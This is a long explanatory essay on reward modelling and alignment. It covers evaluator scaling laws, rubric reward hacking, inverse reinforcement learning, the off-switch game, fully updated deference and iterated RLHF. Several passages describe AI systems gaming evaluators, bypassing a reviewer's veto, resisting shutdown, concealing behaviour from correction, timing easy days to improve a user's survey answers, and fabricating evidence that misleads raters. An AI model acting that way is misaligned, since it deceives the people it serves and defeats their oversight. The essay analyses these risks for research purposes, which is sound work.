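Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is now the permitted KL divergence (not the number of drafts), the best achievable gain in value grows roughly as

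√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The value of the best of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. The KL limit restricts the gain in a similar way, and the tighter of the two limits determines the result.

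They tested the part of the law that concerns data, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest evaluator, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted that evaluator's results almost equally well. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold standard's preference.

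If the law holds, evaluators improve with data, but slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Each further nat of useful optimisation requires nearly three times as many comparisons. The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover retraining the evaluator on new answers as the system changes. Like the earlier experiment, this one involved no people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full training to future work.

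*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the hospital's situation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained systems on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric that listed the criteria for a good answer. An AI evaluator decided which criteria an answer met. Some runs used a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked the results using three frontier models as a reference, none of which took part in training.

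Before training, the weak evaluator disagreed with the majority of the reference models on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones. The strong evaluator disagreed on 8% of each. For criteria that the evaluator newly credited during training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three reference models rejected the credit. With the weak evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Optimisation magnified the difference between the evaluators. The weak one began with two to three times as many disagreements as the strong one, but overall it gave about seven times as many false credits.

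On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the system trained with the weak evaluator peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the better evaluator kept improving. This is good evidence that a better evaluator can greatly reduce the problem.

But the stronger evaluator, which made fewer errors in applying the rubrics, could not correct errors in the rubrics themselves. When frontier models judged the answers without seeing the rubrics, they preferred the original system to the trained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, though Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlations to support this explanation. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it could easily miss the same decline.

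### Measuring the evaluators

To judge an evaluator before training a system on its scores, developers usually use a benchmark, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is labelled. The evaluator's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the labelled answer higher.

Another evaluator often supplies the labels. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists JudgerBench, a benchmark for which people provided the preferences and language models wrote the critiques. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that automatic metrics, which score the quality of a model's output, do the same job as reward models and often generate the data used to train reward models. Researchers rarely ask which metric produced that data.

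Gehrmann also tested an old translation metric on difficult pairs from a reward-model benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, the metric was right on 86% of pairs, while GPT-4o, a far larger model, was right on 80%. For Chinese into English, the metric was right on 59% and GPT-4o on 77%. A single overall score can hide such differences. Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks are much use for reward models built for particular applications.

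Even with perfect labels, accuracy on a benchmark would be an incomplete guide to how well an evaluator works in training. A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, while in training the evaluator scores whatever the system currently produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that measured accuracy may mislead when the two sets differ substantially. Accuracy also gives every pair of answers equal weight, while optimisation favours the answers the evaluator scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where an evaluator has to tell excellent from merely very good. An evaluator could get most of its accuracy from easy pairs and still be unreliable at this distinction.

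The evidence from training fits this account. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between an evaluator's accuracy and the performance of systems trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide for best-of-K, but that high accuracy is necessary, not sufficient, for success in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) compared systems trained with two evaluators that had similar results on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one system kept improving on tests of science, coding and following instructions, while the other's results collapsed.

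The survey's remedy is to require that benchmark scores correlate with the performance of the trained systems. That would make benchmarks more useful, but researchers need another evaluator to judge the trained systems before they can check the correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three frontier models for this and checked them against human graders. The models agreed with the graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

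## Can an evaluator learn what people value from what they do?

The evaluators in those experiments all relied on standards somebody had supplied as labels, rubrics or another model's scores. If nobody can write the target value down, an evaluator might infer it from people's behaviour instead. For example, a patient who takes her tablets every morning presumably wants to get better, and an evaluator could infer that without a definition of "better".

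### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The machine should then serve that reward function without adopting it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns, from watching people in the morning, that they want coffee. The robot should then make coffee for them rather than come to want it for itself.

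Copying people would be simpler, but a system that copies a doctor's summaries also copies the doctor's mistakes. A system that had learned what the doctor was trying to achieve could do better. *What is ambitious value learning?* uses the term for the most demanding version of this idea, in which a machine learns everything people care about well enough to pursue it better than they can. To do so, it has to work out which of their actions were mistakes.

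Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. More observation can remove much of the rest. Someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee or be short of money, and seeing what she does on payday helps show which. But people aren't perfectly rational, and this creates an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

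### One missed scan, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions.

Suppose that the patient with the nodule never books her second scan. Each of these pairs predicts exactly that:

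| Planner | Reward for booking | Reward for skipping | How a machine would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 0 | 1 | Stop the reminders |
| Always takes the worst option | 0 | −1 | Book the scan |
| Skips, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing would help or harm her |
| Takes the best option unless it frightens her | 1 | 0 | Calm her fears and book the scan |

Most people would guess that she is frightened, but her behaviour fits the other explanations equally well. Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and the same explanations still fit. She is perfectly rational if the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. If those rewards are reversed, the same behaviour makes her perfectly irrational, because she always chooses the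 worst option. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the behaviour she shows. So whatever the machine decides to do for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must generate the patient's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations on which she is perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or indifferent add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

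A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly fear affects her and for which kinds of appointment. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to capture details like these. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture. The proof shows only that the unrealistic ones are simple, and it assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

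More worryingly, a preference for simple explanations also cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse every reward in the realistic explanation and make the planner treat each reward as its opposite, the new program is only slightly longer and predicts the same behaviour.

### Assumptions about human error

Learning people's values may still be possible. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not derive from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would let a machine infer the rest from data.

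The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The hospital already relies on this assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model it uses to turn the doctors' comparisons into scores treats their mistakes as this kind of noise.

The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose the patient skips the scan on four of five chances to book it. On the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% chance of skipping means she values skipping about 1.4 points (the natural logarithm of 4) more than booking. If fear keeps producing the same result, further observation only increases the machine's confidence in the wrong answer. A machine given an accurate model of how fear distorts her choices could infer from the same record that she wants the scan. Researchers have built such models for particular biases,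 such as giving too much weight to the near future. These models narrow the possible explanations, but somebody has to decide which biases to include.

The machine could simply ask her. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests learning first how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. Someone replies that this also assumes a model of human error, in which people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The replier considers this model better than most, but the first commenter admits to being "almost certainly" mistaken about how they want their own life to go. As on Demski's ladder, people would have to specify how to learn the values instead of specifying the values themselves.

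### A machine that is unsure of its goal

If a machine's first guess about people's values is likely to be wrong, it would help for the machine to take this into account. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

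The person now has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to her and a staple 0.52. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. But the robot would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as if nobody were watching would misunderstand such lessons.

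Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the hospital's system has a batch of summaries ready to send. It estimates an 80% chance that the batch will do 10 points of good and a 20% chance that it will do 20 points of harm. Sending the batch immediately is worth 4 points on average (8 − 4). If a doctor who never makes mistakes can review the batch and block it, waiting for the review is worth 8 points on average, because no harmful batch goes out. A system that maximises expected value will therefore wait.

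As the system becomes more certain, it gains less by waiting. If the chance of harm is only 1%, sending immediately is worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9. If the doctor also wrongly blocks one good batch in twenty, waiting is worth about 9.4 points, so the system will bypass the doctor. It would still have waited for the same doctor when the chance of harm was 20%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its goal has reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't think deference is always desirable. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler on board switch it off.

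### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to this approach is that the AI's deference may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is uncertain which of several goals is right but believes that people's behaviour reflects the answer. When its programmers try to switch it off, it concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose two equally likely goals remain, and the AI can score up to 100 on either. A compromise between them would score 40 on whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 60, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal and score 90. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing by deferring. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist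 shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that observation can't reveal the right goal. Arbital argues that this belief would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI accepts shutdown because it expects people to pursue the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them.

How much this matters depends on the AI's learning rule. If the rule leads it to the target value, the AI will do what people want even after it stops deferring. The danger is an AI that stops deferring after learning the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and is certain this means filling the universe with paperclips, but is unsure which colour people like best. The hospital could make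 the same mistake with a system that is certain patients want reassurance but unsure whether they prefer long or short summaries.

Deference can fail even before the AI has learned all it can. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which an error in the programmers' description of the possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. People would then want to correct the learning rule. But Arbital argues that an AI would by default resist a change to its learning rule just as it would resist a change to a fixed goal, so the problem moves from the goal to the learning rule.

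Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the AI people would want instead, one that allows for errors in its own formula for learning from them. This doubt is hard to express in a form that the AI cannot resolve by applying the same formula. Carey recommends relying on weaker assumptions, for example that the programmers got one small, verified module right rather than the whole description of human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from value learning. It gives the system several reward functions in strict order of priority, so rules about shutdown and tampering take precedence over the task. These priorities don't fade as the system learns, but people still have to specify them correctly.

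The objection shows that an uncertain system still needs a sound learning rule. But uncertainty can still help. In the hospital example, the uncertain system accepted a doctor's veto that a more confident one ignored. The argument also concerns systems that calculate expected value over an explicit set of possible goals, and developers don't train chatbots that way.

### Inferring values from other values

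Better learning rules might still be possible. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about far more than they ever demonstrate. We know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without seeing them run away from one, because it follows from their more basic wish to stay healthy.

On this account, most values are connected by beliefs about what leads to what. An outcome's value is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose someone rates catching flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination is then worth 6 points to her (0.06 × 100), even if she has never had one. Similarly, if the patient wants to live and believes that early scans save lives, a machine with this information can infer that she values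 the scan she skipped.

This improves on treating every choice as separate evidence, and it helps most in new situations, where there is no behavior to learn from yet. But it doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. The formula still holds if every value in the calculation changes sign, so someone who wanted flu and valued vaccination at −6 would have equally coherent values. The machine can rule this out only because de Font-Reaulx assumes that people act at least roughly rationally on their values, and that the machine starts with an accurate sample of those values and a model of what people believe.

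False beliefs raise a further question, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. If someone wants to smoke only because he believes it is harmless, should an AI help him smoke or serve the preference he would have if he knew the facts? More data about the smoker won't answer this, because the question is which of his preferences should count.

### Modelling what raters believe

Beliefs also affect the ratings that developers use for training. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting a person's feedback in light of what that person believed the AI had done. They aim to supervise systems whose work people can no longer judge reliably.

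Suppose a doctor gives a summary 2 points for plain language and 5 for making sure the patient knows the date of the next scan. She wrongly believes that the booking office still sends the date to every patient, so she gives all 7 points to a plainly worded summary with no date. An ordinary reward model would learn that a summary earns full marks without a date. A model of her beliefs would attribute 5 of the 7 points to the date she thought the patient would receive.

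To separate the 5 from the 2, the machine also needs ratings from cases where she believed the patient would not get the date. If she always believed the office would send it, the machine can learn only the total of 7 from her ratings. Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains and when it disappears.

The method depends on knowing what the doctor believed. If she had forgotten about the date, the model would attribute to her a concern that played no part in her rating. Lang and Forré therefore replace the requirement for an exact model of her beliefs with a "covering" model, which only has to be able to represent her actual beliefs and values among other possibilities. Such a model is easier to build, but a richer model can also leave more explanations of the same ratings. They suggest building covering models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.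 The proposal would then depend on whether those models represent people's beliefs and values well enough.

### Do language models already know what people value?

Some alignment researchers think that language models already represent what people value, or nearly do. The models learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, full of praise, complaints, advice and moral argument, which is hard to do without some representation of what people care about. A current chatbot could probably explain why a summary that leaves out the second scan is dangerous, even if no doctor had labelled an example for it. On this view, developers only have to point to that representation, perhaps with a modest number of examples, rather than write human values down or work them out from behaviour.

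This would make specification much easier, because a few examples can pick out a concept that would take volumes to define. It also answers part of Armstrong and Mindermann's challenge, because human writing is full of the assumptions people share about one another's mistakes, and a model trained on it can learn them. Developers still have to choose to use these assumptions, and to have the model follow what people approve of on reflection when that differs from what they usually write.

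Giving a machine a simple pointer to human data, so that it can learn values from it, is also harder than it sounds. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that somebody must still specify what counts as a human and how to interpret the data. The hospital's labels illustrate the difficulty. A language model may represent both "this summary would leave the patient correctly informed" and "a doctor would say that this summary would leave the patient correctly informed". The doctors' labels fit both concepts when the doctors are right but fit the second better when they are wrong, so training on those labels favours predicting what doctors would say over judging whether the patient would be correctly informed.

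To find out which concept the evaluator had learned, the hospital would need cases where the doctors approved a summary but the patient misunderstood it. Even the right representation would have to stay accurate under optimisation pressure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak evaluator whose false credits multiplied was itself a language model.

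## Does it help that humans keep updating the evaluator?

An evaluator will start out with errors, whether people write it or a machine infers it from their behaviour. People can correct these errors as they find them, and some designs make this correction a permanent part of the system.

### Silver and Sutton's two loops

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that a system trained on such scores cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it tasted good, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

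Their design has two loops. In the inner loop, the system learns to maximise a reward that combines several measurements. In the outer loop, the user's reports of her satisfaction change how those measurements are combined.

Their example is a user who wants to get fitter; the numbers here are invented. The reward function starts by giving one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A hard plan, with 20,000 steps and six hours of sleep a day, earns 26 points. A gentle plan, with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep, earns 18, so the inner loop chooses the hard plan. A week later the user reports being exhausted. The outer loop cuts the reward for a thousand steps to a quarter of a point and doubles the reward for an hour of sleep. The hard plan now earns 17 points and the gentle one 18.5, so the system switches to the gentle plan.

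The user gave one rating that week, while her tracker supplied thousands of readings. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of automatic learning in this way. They also see a safety benefit. If a system told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward function could change long before the system used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games them, but concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

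The outer loop also relies on a proxy, satisfaction, which is the same measure that misled the hospital. Reported satisfaction also depends on when people are asked. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between two alignment researchers, remembers trips to a theme park on which queues took up about 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. A system that learned from ratings given afterwards would put too little weight on shortening the queues.

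### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail with a sufficiently powerful system. If the reward function counts the steps that a wearable tracker registers, the system can score higher by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Real-world measurements can be exploited this way because somebody has to decide what counts as a step. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in robotics, where a person, a written check or a learned model must judge each attempt, and training can reinforce the judge's errors. Byrnes doesn't think including the user's feedback in the reward helps, because the system could then score higher by pressuring the user into giving good ratings.

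Silver and Sutton might answer that the outer loop would catch such behaviour. Byrnes finds their description of that loop vague and offers a reconstruction in which the user has two buttons, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses her presses to set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements, and the main system maximises the weighted total. Byrnes calls the range of possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every weighting leads a powerful system to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. In the fitness example, any weighting that rewards registered steps also rewards the paint shaker.

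This objection assumes that the system pursues one of these reward functions to its limit, but Silver and Sutton expect people to change the function before that happens. A user who found her tracker on a paint shaker would press "bad", and engineers could then require the steps to match her heart rate. The disagreement is therefore about whether people notice the problem in time and whether the system lets them act on it.

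Byrnes accepts that for now developers can usually correct a system that misbehaves. They already train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep producing impressive and profitable systems until one of them plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, a system that expects correction could hide whatever would prompt it. Clumsy early attempts at concealment would be a warning, but Byrnes fears that developers would train those away too and believe they had solved the problem.

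Byrnes also considers giving the system short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. That might reduce its incentive to resist correction, but the system would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main advantages of their approach.

A commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve most reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes agreed that companies could probably use existing methods to train away flagrant lying and cheating, because feedback about it is easy to get. Cheating that nobody notices would remain. No experiment supports Byrnes's prediction, which concerns future systems that learn almost everything by trial and error. Byrnes did not extend it to the chatbots of 2025, which learned most of their habits from human writing.

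### Frozen and updated evaluators

A frozen evaluator keeps the same errors for as long as the system trains, which gives the system time to find them, as Gao and colleagues showed. Updating the evaluator lets developers remove errors as they find them, but it also gives the system an incentive to influence what the updaters see and believe, because their opinions help determine its future rewards.

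In the fitness example, the hard plan earns 26 points a day under the original weights. Once the user has complained, the best plan earns 18.5. A system that kept her from complaining would therefore gain 7.5 points a day. It could do this by scheduling an easy day just before each weekly survey, which would improve her answers without making the rest of the week less exhausting.

Whether a system would learn this trick depends on its training. Developers usually train a chatbot on one short exchange at a time, and they score each answer without considering how it might affect next month's evaluator. Silver and Sutton want systems that learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years. Such a system could learn that users don't change the reward function when they are content.

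Human feedback can favour deception even when the system learns from one answer at a time. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant points out that raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training gradually favours those that are harder to catch. The participant then considers a static alternative in which people rate descriptions of outcomes taken from fiction or news reports, and developers train a reward model on those ratings. The system would have no influence over what the raters saw, so training would not select for descriptions that fooled them. But the system would learn to game the reward model just as it would have gamed the raters, and the participant concludes that the static scheme "just pushes the problem back one step".

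Pushing the proxy problem back a step may still reduce the harm. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people can reject an answer they recognise as bad, even if the reward model rated it highly, so such an answer is less dangerous than one that also fools people.

The other participant in the dialogue argues that a reward model can safely be a little wrong, as long as it is roughly right everywhere. The danger comes from kinds of outcome where it is wildly wrong. This is a serious problem for static ratings, because people who rate outcomes in advance can't foresee all the strange ones a capable system might cause. The first participant hopes a trillion varied examples would cover everything that matters. The second expects a system trained hard on ratings to end up pursuing the rating process itself, however many examples it has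 seen.

Developers could instead stop training the system while its motives still look good. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma in a later post, *Reward Function Design*. If training keeps fitting a system's motives to the reward function, the system comes to exploit the function's errors. If training stops early, the system's motives depend on what it happened to learn first, and those motives may generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes thinks selective limits on training could help, but has no general solution.

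### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much regular updates help. In each of four rounds, the current system wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a labeller picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the system against it. The labeller was a fixed model with seven billion parameters that stood in for people, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and the system had 410 million, which is tiny by current standards.

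In the first round, the labeller's scores fell below zero once the system had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting model. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at large divergences. The reward model's scores also came closer to the labeller's with each round, because each new reward model trained on the kinds of answer the system had recently learned to give.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round. Training each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still gave much better results than the first round, so updating did more than add data. When the reward models were small, averaging the scores of all of them so far worked no better than using the newest one. With larger reward models, averaging came close to keeping all the comparisons by the fourth round.

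For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method. In every round, the spread of the reward model's scores began to diverge from the labeller's again once the system had moved far enough from its starting model.

The results also depended on which version of the system each round started from. The most reliable method was to go back to the original system and train it against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued with the previous round's system, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score from the labeller never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the long training, which had left its answers with too little variety. Starting from a blend of older and newer versions gave steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the runs that had gone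 badly wrong.

So a better evaluator doesn't automatically repair a system that has learned to exploit a worse one. This is a difficulty for Silver and Sutton's proposal, because a system that learns continuously for years would carry over what it learned from earlier versions of its reward function. The hospital would do better to retrain from a saved copy of its original system.

The labeller in this experiment applied the same standard in every round, and its judgement was correct by definition, so the system's answers could not mislead it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that updates can correct a reward model's errors on new kinds of answer, but it couldn't show what happens when the answers mislead the people who supply the updates.

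### Effects on human raters

Wen and colleagues studied that problem with human evaluators. In one task, a system chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

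The researchers trained the systems on rewards that imitated human judgement. For the stories, they used reward models trained on people's ratings. For the programs, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because in a pilot study people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

After training, people approved of more answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. Approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points for the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14 for the programs. People's overall error rate in judging the programs rose from 31% to 46%. They also accepted more of the wrong answers; with one of the story reward models, the share rose from 41% to 65%. The trained systems made up evidence or quoted it selectively, and they wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

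The raters had not become less skilled. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and the errors in the later answers were harder to spot. An automated detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the later answers.

Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story task and found that the reward model was not given the story. It could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right. The system being trained was given only the beginning of each story. They used GPT-4o to check these shortened stories, and it classified about 87%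 as lacking enough information to answer the question. On those stories, the system could do little except guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the two versions of the story task. They gave the whole story to both the system and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the whole story therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but something else in the new set-up must have helped to stop the reward hacking.

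They did not repeat the study with human raters or repair the programming task, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because real raters often have limited information too. Both sides agree that training on approval can reward a system for misleading people, but the size of the effect in well-run training remains uncertain.

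For the hospital, the dispute suggests that what its doctors can see matters more than how often the engineers update the evaluator. Doctors can reward accuracy when they have the original report. If they see only the summary, they can reward little except plausibility, and an evaluator retrained on those judgements will favour plausible summaries too.

### Tampering and misspecification

An evaluator is misspecified if its scores differ from the target value even when nobody interferes with it. Better training data might fix misspecification, but it can't stop a system from tampering with the evaluator or with the people who update it.

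Regular updates blur this distinction. A system that wins the doctors' approval with a misleading summary is exploiting their errors, but the summary also changes the evaluator once engineers retrain it on that approval.

In theory, a change of design can remove the incentive to corrupt the evaluator. Suppose the fitness system could make its reward program report a million points a day while the user sat at home, taking 3,000 steps and sleeping seven hours. A system that chooses the plan with the highest expected report would corrupt the program. But engineers could build a system that predicts how each plan would affect the user's steps and sleep, then scores that prediction with its current reward function. Under the original weights, corrupting the program scores 10 points and the hard plan scores 26, so the system has no incentive to corrupt it. Daniel Dewey described such systems in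 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers.

The reward function is still wrong under this design. The system scores the hard plan at 26 points and the gentle one at 18, so it still chooses the hard plan and exhausts the user. It also has a reason to resist correction, because a complaint that led to the gentle plan would lower the score by 8 points a day under the current weights. Arbital makes the same point about learning rules, which an AI would by default protect from its own programmers.

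Engineers could try to avoid this by making the system uncertain about the user's wishes, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so that it treats her complaint as evidence about its goal. But changing her wishes might be easier than satisfying them. For example, the system could persuade her to expect less.

Changing where the feedback comes from can also help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from the situation itself, so one that corrupts the feedback can seem better than it is. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues described an alternative in which feedback about one situation comes from another. A system can then learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt. For instance, the fitness user could review a record of her whole week several days later, instead of answering a survey right after an easy day. This still requires enough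 of her feedback to be sound.

Even sound feedback covers only what people detect. Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that a learning system can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. If the doctors mark down every misleading summary they notice, the system could learn either not to mislead them or to mislead them only in ways they won't notice. Byrnes expects systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning to learn the second. He is looking for reward functions that depend partly on what a system is thinking, as human social instincts seem to, but has no finished design. Such a reward function would need an evaluator that reads the system's thoughts correctly, and training against that evaluator could favour thoughts that only look harmless.

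## Do outcomes that can be checked end the regress?

If the regress ends anywhere, the best candidates are outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as formal proofs, exact answers, program tests and events in the world. An invalid proof stays invalid however it is worded, whereas a doctor might approve a summary because it misled her. Relying on any of these outcomes removes some human judgement from the evaluation, but not all of it.

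### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose, and a program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program checks only the proof, so a persuasive explanation can't make a faulty one pass.

The checker can also grade work that nobody yet knows how to do. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes a benchmark of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system scores only by submitting a Lean proof or disproof that passes a checker designed to withstand cheating. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Epoch AI could grade these solutions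 without having correct answers to compare them with.

The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because no natural number is below zero. The statement "(n − 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false, since n = 3 gives 5. Someone who overlooked this convention when translating a conjecture could get a valid disproof that depends on the convention and provides no information about the conjecture.

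Epoch AI took 50 of its statements from an existing collection and had AI translate the other 18. These passed a first review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. It also assumes that Lean has bugs, though it expects them to let through very few false proofs. A checker also could not choose the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered significant and difficult, an approach Epoch AI calls highly subjective.

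Somebody still has to judge the statement, but that is far less work than judging the proof. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the shorter proof could cite. To trust the Lean proof, a reader has to check only the statement and the definitions it uses.

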